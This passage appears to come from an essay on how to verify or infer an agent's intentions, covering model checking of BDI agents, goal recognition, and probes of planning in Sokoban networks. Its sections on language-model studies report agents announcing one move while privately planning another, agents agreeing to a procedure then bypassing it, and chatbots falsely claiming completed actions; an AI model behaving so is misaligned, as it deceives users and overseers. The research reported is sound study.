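The specification language is also simpler. The operators for belief and intention apply only to basic statements such as "I have milk", and they can't be nested. Muller, Fisher and colleagues call such operators "shallow" in *Automated verification of multi-agent programs*. The language can't express Rao and Georgeff's condition that the agent no longer believes success is possible on any branch. Instead, the programmer has to give the agent a separate belief, such as no_milk, and write the rule for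 when to adopt it. If the rule is that Bobby adopts no_milk whenever it rains, Bobby can abandon the shopping on a wet day and still pass both tests, so someone has to check that the agent adopts no_milk only when it no longer believes it can get milk.

Leask finds the logics hard to turn into working agents, and also says that agent languages usually satisfy only some of the logics' requirements for rationality.

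### Checkers for agent programs

The earlier agent checkers translated agent programs into languages that existing model checkers could read. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) introduced a variation of AgentSpeak and showed how to translate its programs into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. They later also translated AgentSpeak programs into Java to check them with Java PathFinder, which explores all the ways a Java program can run. In both cases, the result applies to the original agent only if the translation preserves its behaviour.

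Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, avoids this step for agent languages whose interpreters are written in Java with a particular toolkit. It runs the agent's own program in the interpreter and follows every possible execution. This is slow because the checker has to work through the interpreter's operations as well as the agent's decisions. In 2012, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues said AJPF was relatively slow because it was the first system of its kind. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) still describes it as particularly slow.

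 Researchers have since found ways to export AJPF's models to faster checkers, including Spin and PRISM, which can also calculate probabilities.

### Four satellites and a broken thruster

Dennis and colleagues' main case study is a program for controlling satellites in low Earth orbit. Each satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is visible from a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so it has to make some decisions on its own. In the scenario, several satellites have to move into formation. Each has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the satellite can switch lines if one ruptures.

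The decision-making agent is written in Gwendolen, a BDI language similar to AgentSpeak. Conventional control software steers the satellite, and a separate component translates measurements into beliefs the agent can use. For example, it might turn a drop in fuel pressure into the belief that the x thruster is broken. Dennis and colleagues checked only the agent. They read the translating component's code to find out which beliefs it could produce, then replaced everything outside the agent with a small program that supplied these beliefs at random. The checker explored every possible result of each random choice, so it covered both cases where an action worked and cases where it didn't.

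The simplest property concerns a satellite whose thrusters never fail. If it always receives a plan when it asks for one, and carrying out the plan always leads it to believe that it is in position, then it will eventually believe that it is maintaining its place in the middle of the line. The two conditions are assumptions about the rest of the system, and they are part of the formula. The first, for example, is:

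□( the agent asks for a plan → ◇BEL(I have a plan) )

Other properties allowed for broken thrusters or concerned a lead agent that assigns positions to four satellites:

| Property checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no failures, the satellite eventually believes it is maintaining its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Any thruster may fail: it eventually believes it is maintaining its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
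| Only the x thruster may fail, and repairs work: it eventually believes it is maintaining its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A satellite reports that it is in position only if it believes so | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| If all the satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| If all respond, the leader can move them from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

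These times are for a laptop with a 2.8 GHz dual-core processor. In the property about repairs, only the x thruster could fail, because letting all three fail made the problem too large to check in a reasonable time.

Before the program was checked, its developers had tested it in simulation, using a "gremlin" agent to introduce hardware failures, and in the laboratory, where they pushed model satellites off course by hand. The checker still found situations for which the agent had no plan. In one, news that another thruster was broken arrived after the satellite had already abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster reported a fault again after the satellite had repaired it. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases, which a tester could easily miss because they occur only when information arrives in an unusual order.

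The study shows that this kind of checking works on a program not designed for it, but its results about commitment are limited. The property that allows any thruster to fail resembles the one we checked for Bobby, but a satellite could satisfy it by noticing a broken thruster and doing nothing. The property about repairs requires the satellite to get into position, but only on the assumption that a broken thruster never leads the satellite to abandon the manoeuvre.

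Dennis and colleagues do check a property about intention in a simpler example, where a robot lifts rubble off a trapped person: once the robot believes it knows where the person is, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep the intention after forming it. None of the properties in the study requires an agent to keep an intention until it believes it has succeeded or can't succeed, although the specification language could express this.

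A proof also covers only the formula as written. One of the properties is meant to ensure that the leader never assigns a satellite to two positions at once. As printed, the formula only rules out assigning a satellite to the left, middle and right all at once, so the leader could still assign it to both the left and the middle. This may only be a misprint, but a reader who relied on the English description wouldn't notice it.

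### From beliefs to facts

All these properties concern what the agent believes and does, not what happens to it. Dennis and colleagues chose these properties because they think nobody can fully verify an autonomous system together with its environment. They prefer to prove what the agent will decide, whatever information it receives, and to state any assumptions about the environment separately.

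They illustrate this with another robot, which searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that it will actually find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. The proof fails if the person can move, because the two might keep missing each other.

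A less visible assumption in the satellite study is that the agent's information can change only when the agent acts, because the checker treats reasoning as instantaneous. A real satellite could receive news while it is still working out what to do. People also listed the possible inputs by hand and might have missed one. The checker may also consider combinations of inputs that are unlikely to occur. In a study of cruise control, for example, it included cases where the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. A faulty sensor might report this, but every extra combination makes the search longer.

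False beliefs are a more serious problem. The checker proved that the cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front:

□( the car accelerates → BEL(safe) )

If the distance sensor is wrong, the car can satisfy this formula and still crash. A separate analysis of the cars' motion had established which distances are safe, but the two results support each other only if the agent receives correct information about the distance.

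How the requirement about beliefs is written also matters. Dennis and colleagues suggest replacing "nothing bad ever happens" with □BEL(¬bad), which they explain as the agent never believing that something bad happens. But that explanation better fits □¬BEL(bad), which is much easier to satisfy. For example, a car with no sensors would satisfy it, because the car would never believe that it was about to crash.

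Bobby's commitment depends on its beliefs in the same way. If it misreads a sign and concludes that nobody has any milk, it may drop its intention and leave its owner without milk. The proof would still be correct, and Bobby would have kept its commitment as defined, because dropping the intention would violate neither formula.

### Programs with learned parts

Engineers can limit the problem by keeping the decisions in a BDI program and using learning only for narrower tasks. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes this for a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. A neural network might recognise objects in the camera image, but a BDI agent would choose where to go. If an inspector asked why the rover can't go to a certain place, the program would simulate following the instruction to go there and report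 which belief or rule prevented it. The answer would come from the same reasoning process that controls the rover. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented the design.

Others have verified an agent as one part of a larger robot. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a robot that inspects a series of locations. Each of its modules has a contract stating what the module guarantees, and AJPF checks that the Gwendolen agent fulfils its contract.

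A language model could be connected to a BDI program in several ways, and each would affect the proof differently. Suppose Bobby uses a model to determine from its messages whether a shop has milk. The proof still holds if the checker has covered every answer the model could give, but a mistake by the model can now release Bobby from its commitment.

If the model writes new plans for Bobby, the proof no longer covers the program that is running. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) lists work on using generative AI to produce plans for BDI agents. Someone would have to check each new plan before Bobby used it, or prove that Bobby stays within certain limits whatever plans it receives. Dennis and colleagues name both as aims for further work. It is unclear whether anyone has verified a BDI program combined with a language model in either way.

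Many current agents have no BDI program and leave decisions to a language model. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify their behaviour, the usual formal methods are hard to apply because these models work in ordinary language and their outputs are partly random. Researchers have instead developed monitors that compare an agent's behaviour with temporal logic rules as it runs, adding only milliseconds per rule. Before an agent starts, others check the graph of steps it is supposed to follow. A monitor can catch an agent breaking a rule during one run, but unlike a model checker, it doesn't establish what the agent would do in every other run.

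Even a complete search of a trained network's possible outputs wouldn't by itself reveal its commitments. The formula for Bobby contains INTEND(milk), which the checker evaluates by examining Bobby's stores of goals and plans. A trained network has no such stores, so one would first have to find out whether anything inside it plays the same role.

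## What do behaviour and statements reveal about an agent's intentions?

Ben has to judge Ann's intentions by what she does and says, because he can't inspect her mind as a model checker inspects Bobby's program. A company that deals with another company's agent usually has to do the same, because it can't see inside that agent.

### Where is Ann going?

Goal recognition is the task of working out an agent's goal from some of its actions. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), do this with an ordinary planning program. The observer has seen some actions O and has a list of goals the agent might have. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest way to reach G that includes O and the cheapest way that doesn't. The difference in cost is:

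Δ(G) = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

If Δ(G) is negative, an agent with goal G saves effort by doing O, so it is likely to do O. The method turns this difference into a probability and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with how likely each goal was beforehand:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(β·Δ(G)))

P(G | O) is proportional to P(O | G) × P(G)

Here β is a positive number, and a higher β means that the agent more strongly prefers cheap plans.

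Suppose Ann leaves her office at lunchtime, in a town with a grid of streets. The café where Ben is waiting is three blocks north. Her former colleague's favourite restaurant is three blocks north and two west, and the station is three blocks north and two east. Ben thinks the three are equally likely. He is following her on his phone and sees her walk one block north. With β = 1, the formula gives:

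| Destination | Shortest route using that block | Shortest route avoiding it | Δ(G) | P(O given G) | P(G given O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| Restaurant | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.266 |
| Station | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.266 |

Ann could start west for the restaurant or east for the station without lengthening her trip. Only the trip to the café would be two blocks longer if she didn't start north, so seeing her start north raises the café's probability from 0.333 to 0.468.

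If she walks a second block north, Ben will probably become more confident, but the formula gives the same three probabilities. Of the ten shortest routes to the station, six begin with at least one block north and only three with at least two. These counts don't affect the result because the formula compares only the shortest route of each kind, a simplification that Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge.

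They tested the method on simulated agents with hidden goals. In one set of problems, the agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Given a tenth of the agent's actions, the program always ranked the right word first or joint first, but on average six words tied for first. Given every action, the average fell to 1.13. These results came from a planner that always finds an optimal plan, which took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem. A faster planner took under a minute, but even given every action, it ranked the right word first or joint first only 73 per cent of the time.

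Now suppose Ann turns east after the second block. The probability of the café falls to 0.161 and that of the station rises to 0.677. Ben can't tell whether she was going to the station all along or intended to meet him until a minute ago. The formula doesn't help him distinguish these cases, because it assumes that a single goal explains all three blocks.

Even if Ann had walked straight to the café, she might have turned round if she had received a better offer. Her commitment depends on what would have made her turn round, and Ben learns nothing about that by watching an uninterrupted walk. The wired robot's trip to the charger would fit the goal of charging just as well, although that robot has no intentions. The tests on Eva and Mark were more informative because they changed the circumstances, for example by offering both of them a lift home.

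### Intended outcomes and side effects

If there is a bakery at the first corner north of Ann's office, the formula gives "go to the bakery" exactly the same score as "go to the café", though she may only be walking past it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to separate what an agent intends from what merely happens along the way. Imagine that the agent had done something else and that the outcome was guaranteed anyway. If the other action would then have been just as good for the agent, it intended the outcome:

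value of what the agent did ≤ value of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed

In one of their examples, a man sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. Suppose the payout is worth 50 to him, the garage 20, and avoiding the risk of prison 5. He doesn't care about the car. Setting the fire is worth 50 − 20 − 5 = 25, and doing nothing is worth 0.

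| Outcome guaranteed if he does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Did he intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| He receives the payout | 50 | Yes |
| The garage burns down, so the insurer pays | 50 − 20 = 30 | Yes |
| The neighbour's car is destroyed | 0 | No |

Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance payout, knowing the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. If lightning were certain to burn the garage down anyway, he wouldn't need to light a match, so he intends the garage's destruction as a means to the payout. But he would still light the match if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its loss is a side effect he foresees but doesn't intend.

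An agent may also have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. If keeping her money guaranteed her only the tax reduction, she would still give. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to pass the test together if no smaller part of the set would pass. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, because the other three outcomes pass without it.

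An observer usually doesn't know how much an agent values different outcomes, but may be able to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their original definition of intention if the agent does what is best for it in every changed situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They apply the test to two programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player tries to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was right in front of it, the program still went on to the right-hand end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. The other program had trained with coins in many places, and it changed course to collect the coin, so by the same test it had intended to.

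Ward and colleagues say their definition covers the intention with which an agent acts, not an intention for the future. It therefore doesn't apply to a man who decides on Monday to burn his garage on Friday. It also reveals little about commitment. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a persistent goal once it believes it has achieved the goal. The behavioural test checks that the agent stops then, but not that it would keep going if it had a better option, so even an arsonist who would abandon his plan to go to a concert can pass.

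### Testing GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. A user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, but kept giving them if the user said "apple" instead.

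In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the test's criterion, GPT-4 had therefore intended to teach him how to make it, which is an odd result. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm because the user mentioned C-4 explicitly.

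The test requires the observer to guarantee one outcome and change nothing else. With a language model, the observer does this by adding words to the conversation, and those words may change the answer for other reasons. These were also single conversations, so they don't show how often the model would respond the same way.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also points out that it is harder to infer a conversational model's beliefs from its behaviour than a person's. We can often tell what people believe from what they do, and the best evidence that someone meant to deceive is an action that contradicts their stated belief. But a model that only converses can act only by speaking, so if it makes two contradictory statements, it isn't obvious which one reflects its belief. The paper suggests studying models that act as agents, such as coding agents, because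 their actions can contradict their words.

Actions may still be a poor guide to what such an agent has worked out. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents in grid worlds described in text and found that they often represented task-relevant facts more reliably than their behaviour suggested. An observer who assumed that such an agent acts on everything it represents could take a mistake as evidence of a different goal.

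### What does a message commit its sender to?

When programs from different companies exchange messages, the system's designers have to define what the messages mean. An early standard, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defined them by the sender's mental state. Under such a definition, a program that reports goods are in stock must believe they are. Munindar Singh, who criticised Cohen and Levesque's theory, objected that other agents can't observe this belief, so nobody can tell whether a program is following the standard.

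Singh proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, describe such a commitment as having four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

In a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor a result if a condition is met. For example, a merchant who offers goods for sale owes them to the customer if the customer pays. If the customer pays and the goods don't arrive, the merchant has broken the commitment, whatever it believed or intended when it made the offer. Similarly, once Ann has promised to come to lunch, Ben can check at noon whether she has kept her promise, even if he doesn't know what she intended.

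Singh wrote the 2013 paper with eight other researchers. They disagree about much else, but all accept that in systems open to anyone's agents, the meaning of messages must rest on social concepts rather than mental ones. Two of them, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, argue that social commitment alone isn't enough to define what messages mean, and that any account must allow for agents that compete and deceive. Amit Chopra adds that, in practice, messages can cross in transit, so a customer may conclude that the merchant owes it the goods while the merchant concludes that it owes nothing.

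Even where the commitments are clear, a record of kept promises may reveal little about what an agent will do when nobody can check. Suppose two couriers promise to keep fragile parcels upright, and each parcel contains a device that records any tilt. Both keep every promise, but one would do so without the device and the other does so only because of it. A customer who plans to stop using the devices can't tell from the couriers' identical records which one to hire. Singh's proposal works well for judging whether an agent has done what it owed, but the customer needs to know what the agent would do under other conditions, which depends on its intentions and how firmly it keeps them.

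### Do language models do what they announce?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep to the moves they announce. They used six games, each played once, with three to five players who announced a move before choosing one. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, departed from the announced move in 56.6 per cent of cases on average. Another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually didn't acknowledge breaking a promise.

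The experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models were not abandoning their own decisions. The rules also made the announcements non-binding, and some departures from them left everyone at least as well off. The 56.6 per cent figure therefore measures how much weight the models gave to an announcement made in their name, not how often they gave up an intention.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw what the others had announced, and then acted. The rate at which agents broke their announcements varied widely from game to game, even when all five used the same model:

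| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link: 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma: 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link: 0.0% | Volunteer's Dilemma: 61.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons: 10.2% | El Farol Bar: 98.6% |

A model's honesty in one game is therefore weak evidence of its honesty in another. Honesty can also change within a game. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, before they had seen any results. They broke only 6 per cent in the second round and between 12 and 28 per cent after that.

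A broken announcement doesn't always harm anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, usually by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 points each, while the GPT agents, who ordered the expensive meal, earned 2.00. Someone who knew the Llama agents' habits could have predicted nearly all their orders by assuming the opposite of each announcement.

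In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 per cent of them came from agents that privately planned one move, announced another, and then followed their plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone suffers unless someone accepts a loss, only 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's broken announcements followed this pattern. In most cases, it planned and announced the same move, then did something else.

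If Ben had played against these agents, reading their private plans would have protected him in the Diner's Dilemma, where the announcements misreported the plans. It would have helped him much less against GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where he would have known the agent's plan but wrongly expected it to last, as he did with Ann before she accepted a better offer at eleven. Shi and colleagues also warn that the private plan is itself text the model produced and may not reflect the computation behind its choice.

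In *From Apology to Action* (2026), pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and some of their exchanges show how hard it can be to decide what an agent has promised. A Gemini agent announced that it would cooperate in the next round, and both agents did. A Claude agent proposed that both cooperate, then defected while the other cooperated. In another trial, a Claude agent used "cooperation" to describe both agents defecting. If it had promised to "cooperate" in that sense and then defected, it would have done what it meant but broken its promise as the other agent understood it.

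### Checking the record of what an agent did

When an agent does office work or writes software, an observer can check its statements against a log that the agent didn't write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan an agent states at the start, the commands it runs, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the commands.

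*The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses logs to test whether models follow a procedure they have agreed to. Under its default conditions, none of the six models followed it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, agreed to the procedure all ten times and bypassed it each time. When the experimenter removed the tools that let the models delegate work, compliance rose to 75 per cent. The models also complied 97 per cent of the time on tasks such as keeping an audit trail, but at most 4 per cent on reading files themselves or masking private data. The paper has a single author, and the exact figures need replication. But if the pattern holds, an operator who checks only the audit trail would greatly overestimate how well the models follow their other instructions.

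### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot may promise to remind a user about something tomorrow even though it runs only when the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies such promises, building on Singh's account of social commitments. An observer can tell from the chatbot's tools and settings that it can't keep this promise, without waiting until tomorrow.

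Researchers sent 293 requests, such as to set a reminder or remember an allergy, to four small open-weight models. The models had no tools, and nobody had told them that they couldn't act later. In 45.9 per cent of their replies, they made a promise they couldn't keep or claimed to have already done what the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4 per cent. In most of its replies, it openly declined the request or told the user how to get the same result without its help. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own.

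The 45.9 per cent figure is probably higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. The automatic checker sometimes counted an honest refusal as a failure, and Tang and colleagues calculate that the rate would be at least 31.5 per cent if the checker was wrong in every such disputed case. They also wrote about half the requests from templates. With no tools, the small models failed on 51.7 per cent of these but only 26.2 per cent of requests taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands.

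Telling the small models what they couldn't do reduced their failure rate from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent. Giving them a scheduling tool let them keep many promises, but only if they used it before their turn ended. They didn't use the tool for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. Reminding them of their abilities didn't reduce that rate.

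If the model sets the reminder, the user no longer needs to know whether it has an intention or how long that intention would last, because the scheduler will run tomorrow even if nothing in the model still represents the promise. This works only for promises that a simple tool can carry out. If a user asks an agent to negotiate a contract over the next month and never reveal her highest price, no single tool call can ensure that it does so.

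## Can a commitment be found inside a trained network?

Unlike Bobby, a trained network has no store where an inspector could look up its intentions. It turns its input into long lists of numbers, called its activity, and nobody decided in advance what any of them would represent. Researchers look for plans in this activity by reading it with probes and changing it with causal interventions.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

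A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an especially simple one, for a language model that reasons in writing before it answers yes or no. The researchers record the activity just before the reasoning starts. They average it over the questions that the model goes on to answer with yes, do the same for no, and subtract:

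w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between the network's activity x and the vector w. If a high value usually precedes a yes, the activity already contained information about the answer.

The network may not use that information, however. Someone's coat often shows that she is about to go out, but hiding it might not keep her at home. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information with a causal intervention, in which they change the activity and observe what the network does. They can erase part of the activity, add a direction such as w, or copy in activity from a run on a different input (activation patching). If the behaviour changes as they predicted, the activity influences it.

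Even then, she may not have found an intention. Lena's credence that she would go swimming affected whether she packed her bag, but it was still a forecast. Options an agent is only considering can also affect what it does. An intention should also pass the four tests that distinguished Eva's cigar from Mark's relapse: how the agent responds to a setback, whether it looks for means, whether it excludes rival options, and whether it resists a slightly better offer.

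Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on what the network played. Their probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, but this figure applies to positions where the network finds a single best line, so there was little competition between plans. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves, so a future move detected by a probe may be only one candidate. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors can override a chess network's look-ahead, so a network might work out a good line and play something else.

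### Boxes and targets

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, on boards eight squares wide with four boxes. Its designers hadn't given it a model of the rules or a planning procedure, but it solved 97.3 per cent of new puzzles.

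The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board and passes them on to the next tick, so the network could store a plan in them.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would represent, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, or that it never will. They labelled each square by what happened in the rest of the game, then trained a probe to predict the label from the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. The label has five possible values (four directions and "never"), so the probe has only 160 weights.

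For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself instead of the network's activity. They also gave both kinds of probe a wider view of three by three squares. The table gives F1 scores for the network's second layer. A probe scores high, up to a maximum of 1, only if most of the pushes it predicts happen and it predicts most of the pushes that happen.

| Next push off the square | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, nine squares | Board, nine squares |
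|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Down | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Left | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Never | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last row shows why overall accuracy would mislead. The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe can be accurate overall by nearly always predicting "never". The one-square board probe is a weak baseline because the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about directions. The nine-square board probe is a fairer baseline, and probes of the network's activity still score more than twice as high. A good Sokoban program could predict many of the pushes from the whole board, so the comparison shows only that the network has already done most of the computation such a program would need.

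Bush and colleagues also decoded the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, but less accurately. Decoding from one square of the second layer gave scores of 0.82 to 0.83 for the four directions.

### A route takes shape

Together, the decoded pushes form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. To test whether the plans improve with time, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games. This gave the network 15 ticks to compute, and they decoded its plan after each one. The later plans predicted the rest of the game better.

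Some early routes later change. In one puzzle, the first route took a box down a corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced it. In another puzzle, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target.

The agent's behaviour fits this account. Bush and colleagues built puzzles in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the puzzles without extra time steps. It needed three extra time steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long, as expected if the route had to grow back from the far end before it could affect the first push.

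An inspector therefore has to choose the right moment to decode the agent's plan. In the corridor puzzle, she could have decoded a complete route after the first tick and reported a plan that the agent was never going to carry out.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To find out whether the routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent can walk either a short or a long path, and 200 in which it can push a box by either a short or a long route. The agent normally chooses the short one. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activity on the squares of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long one. In symbols, they replaced the activity g at a square with:

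g′ = g + w

Here w is the probe's direction for the answer they wanted the network to represent. As a control, they did the same with directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
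|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the same layer with random probes sent the box the long way in almost a third of cases, so the 56.2 per cent result is less impressive than it looks on its own. The result for the third layer is much more convincing.

In another experiment, Bush and colleagues took 200 levels that the agent always failed without extra time, and edited its plan towards the right first move. The agent then solved levels that it would otherwise have failed, so it is unlikely that the edits only damage the network's ability to find the short route.

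The edits changed what the agent did, but they don't show that an edited plan lasts without repeated intervention. The researchers added the "never" direction again at every step, and kept adding the other direction until the agent had made the move in question.

### Plans in single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe in another network of the same design. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for each square. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Of the 96 channels, 59 carry such information about the paths of the agent or the boxes. The researchers call these path channels.

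Taufeeque and colleagues' most useful experiment for our question tested whether the network relies on a stored plan, since it could in principle work out its whole plan again before every move. They erased what the path channels had stored and made the network recompute it from a single view of the board. The share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent. So the network relies on earlier planning to save later work, and Bratman thought that agents with limited time need intentions mainly for this reason.

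Some of the path channels represent moves well beyond the next few. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right, and later another box has to cross the same square going down. A long-term channel holds the downward push while a short-term channel holds the push to the right. Once the first box has passed, the downward push moves into its own short-term channel. This is a small-scale version of deciding now what to do later. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already found that such a network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead.

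Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different next move, and tested this on 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Agent made the chosen move |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, with a probe's direction | 82.5% |
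| Agent movement, with a probe's direction | 20.7% |

The most effective edits were to the channels that contain the least information about the future. These channels encode only the next move, so they are closer to a motor command than to a decision about a later action. How reliably an edit changes behaviour is therefore a poor measure of how much the edited state resembles an intention.

### Does a probe find what its trainer looked for?

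The person training a probe must decide in advance what it should predict. A sceptic may suspect that, with enough training, a probe would find almost anything. A powerful enough probe could compute the routes itself from information about walls and boxes that the network merely passes along.

The small probes and the comparison with the board answer much of this. Bush and colleagues also showed that their method can fail, when they tested whether the network stores a list of future moves, such as "left in two steps, up in three". These probes took a whole layer as input and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the small ones, yet they predicted the moves only slightly better than probes given the board. The network doesn't seem to hold a dated list like Bobby's database, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Its plan represents where each box will go but not exactly when.

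Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by visual inspection instead of training a probe, but people can see what they expect in pictures too. They checked the labels by testing how well each channel predicted later movements. They then ran an automatic version of this test on four more separately trained networks and found similar channels. They left 21 channels in the original network unlabelled because they could not tell what those channels did.

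They conclude that the earlier probes had found a representation that was "predictive, not causal", because the probes also gave weight to other channels that only happened to vary with the plan. The table of edits supports this for the agent's movements, where edits using the paper's channels worked more than twice as often as edits using the probe. For the boxes, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

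A more basic difficulty is that the labels in these experiments record what later happened, so a successful probe is by definition one that predicts events accurately. In Sokoban, boxes move only when the agent pushes them, so accurate prediction can't show whether the probe has found what the agent intends or only what it expects. We need the four tests to distinguish the two.

### How the Sokoban networks do on the four tests

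Bush and colleagues tested setbacks by adding a wall across a route after the agent had started. In all five examples they show, a new route to the same target replaced the old one. Mark would only have lowered his forecast. Taufeeque and colleagues found part of the mechanism in their own network. A wall produces negative numbers in the path channels, and these spread back along the route and erase it. When the researchers made the numbers positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

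The networks also compute the means of carrying out a plan. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied first computes a route for a box. Other channels then copy this route, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push, and add a path for the agent to get there.

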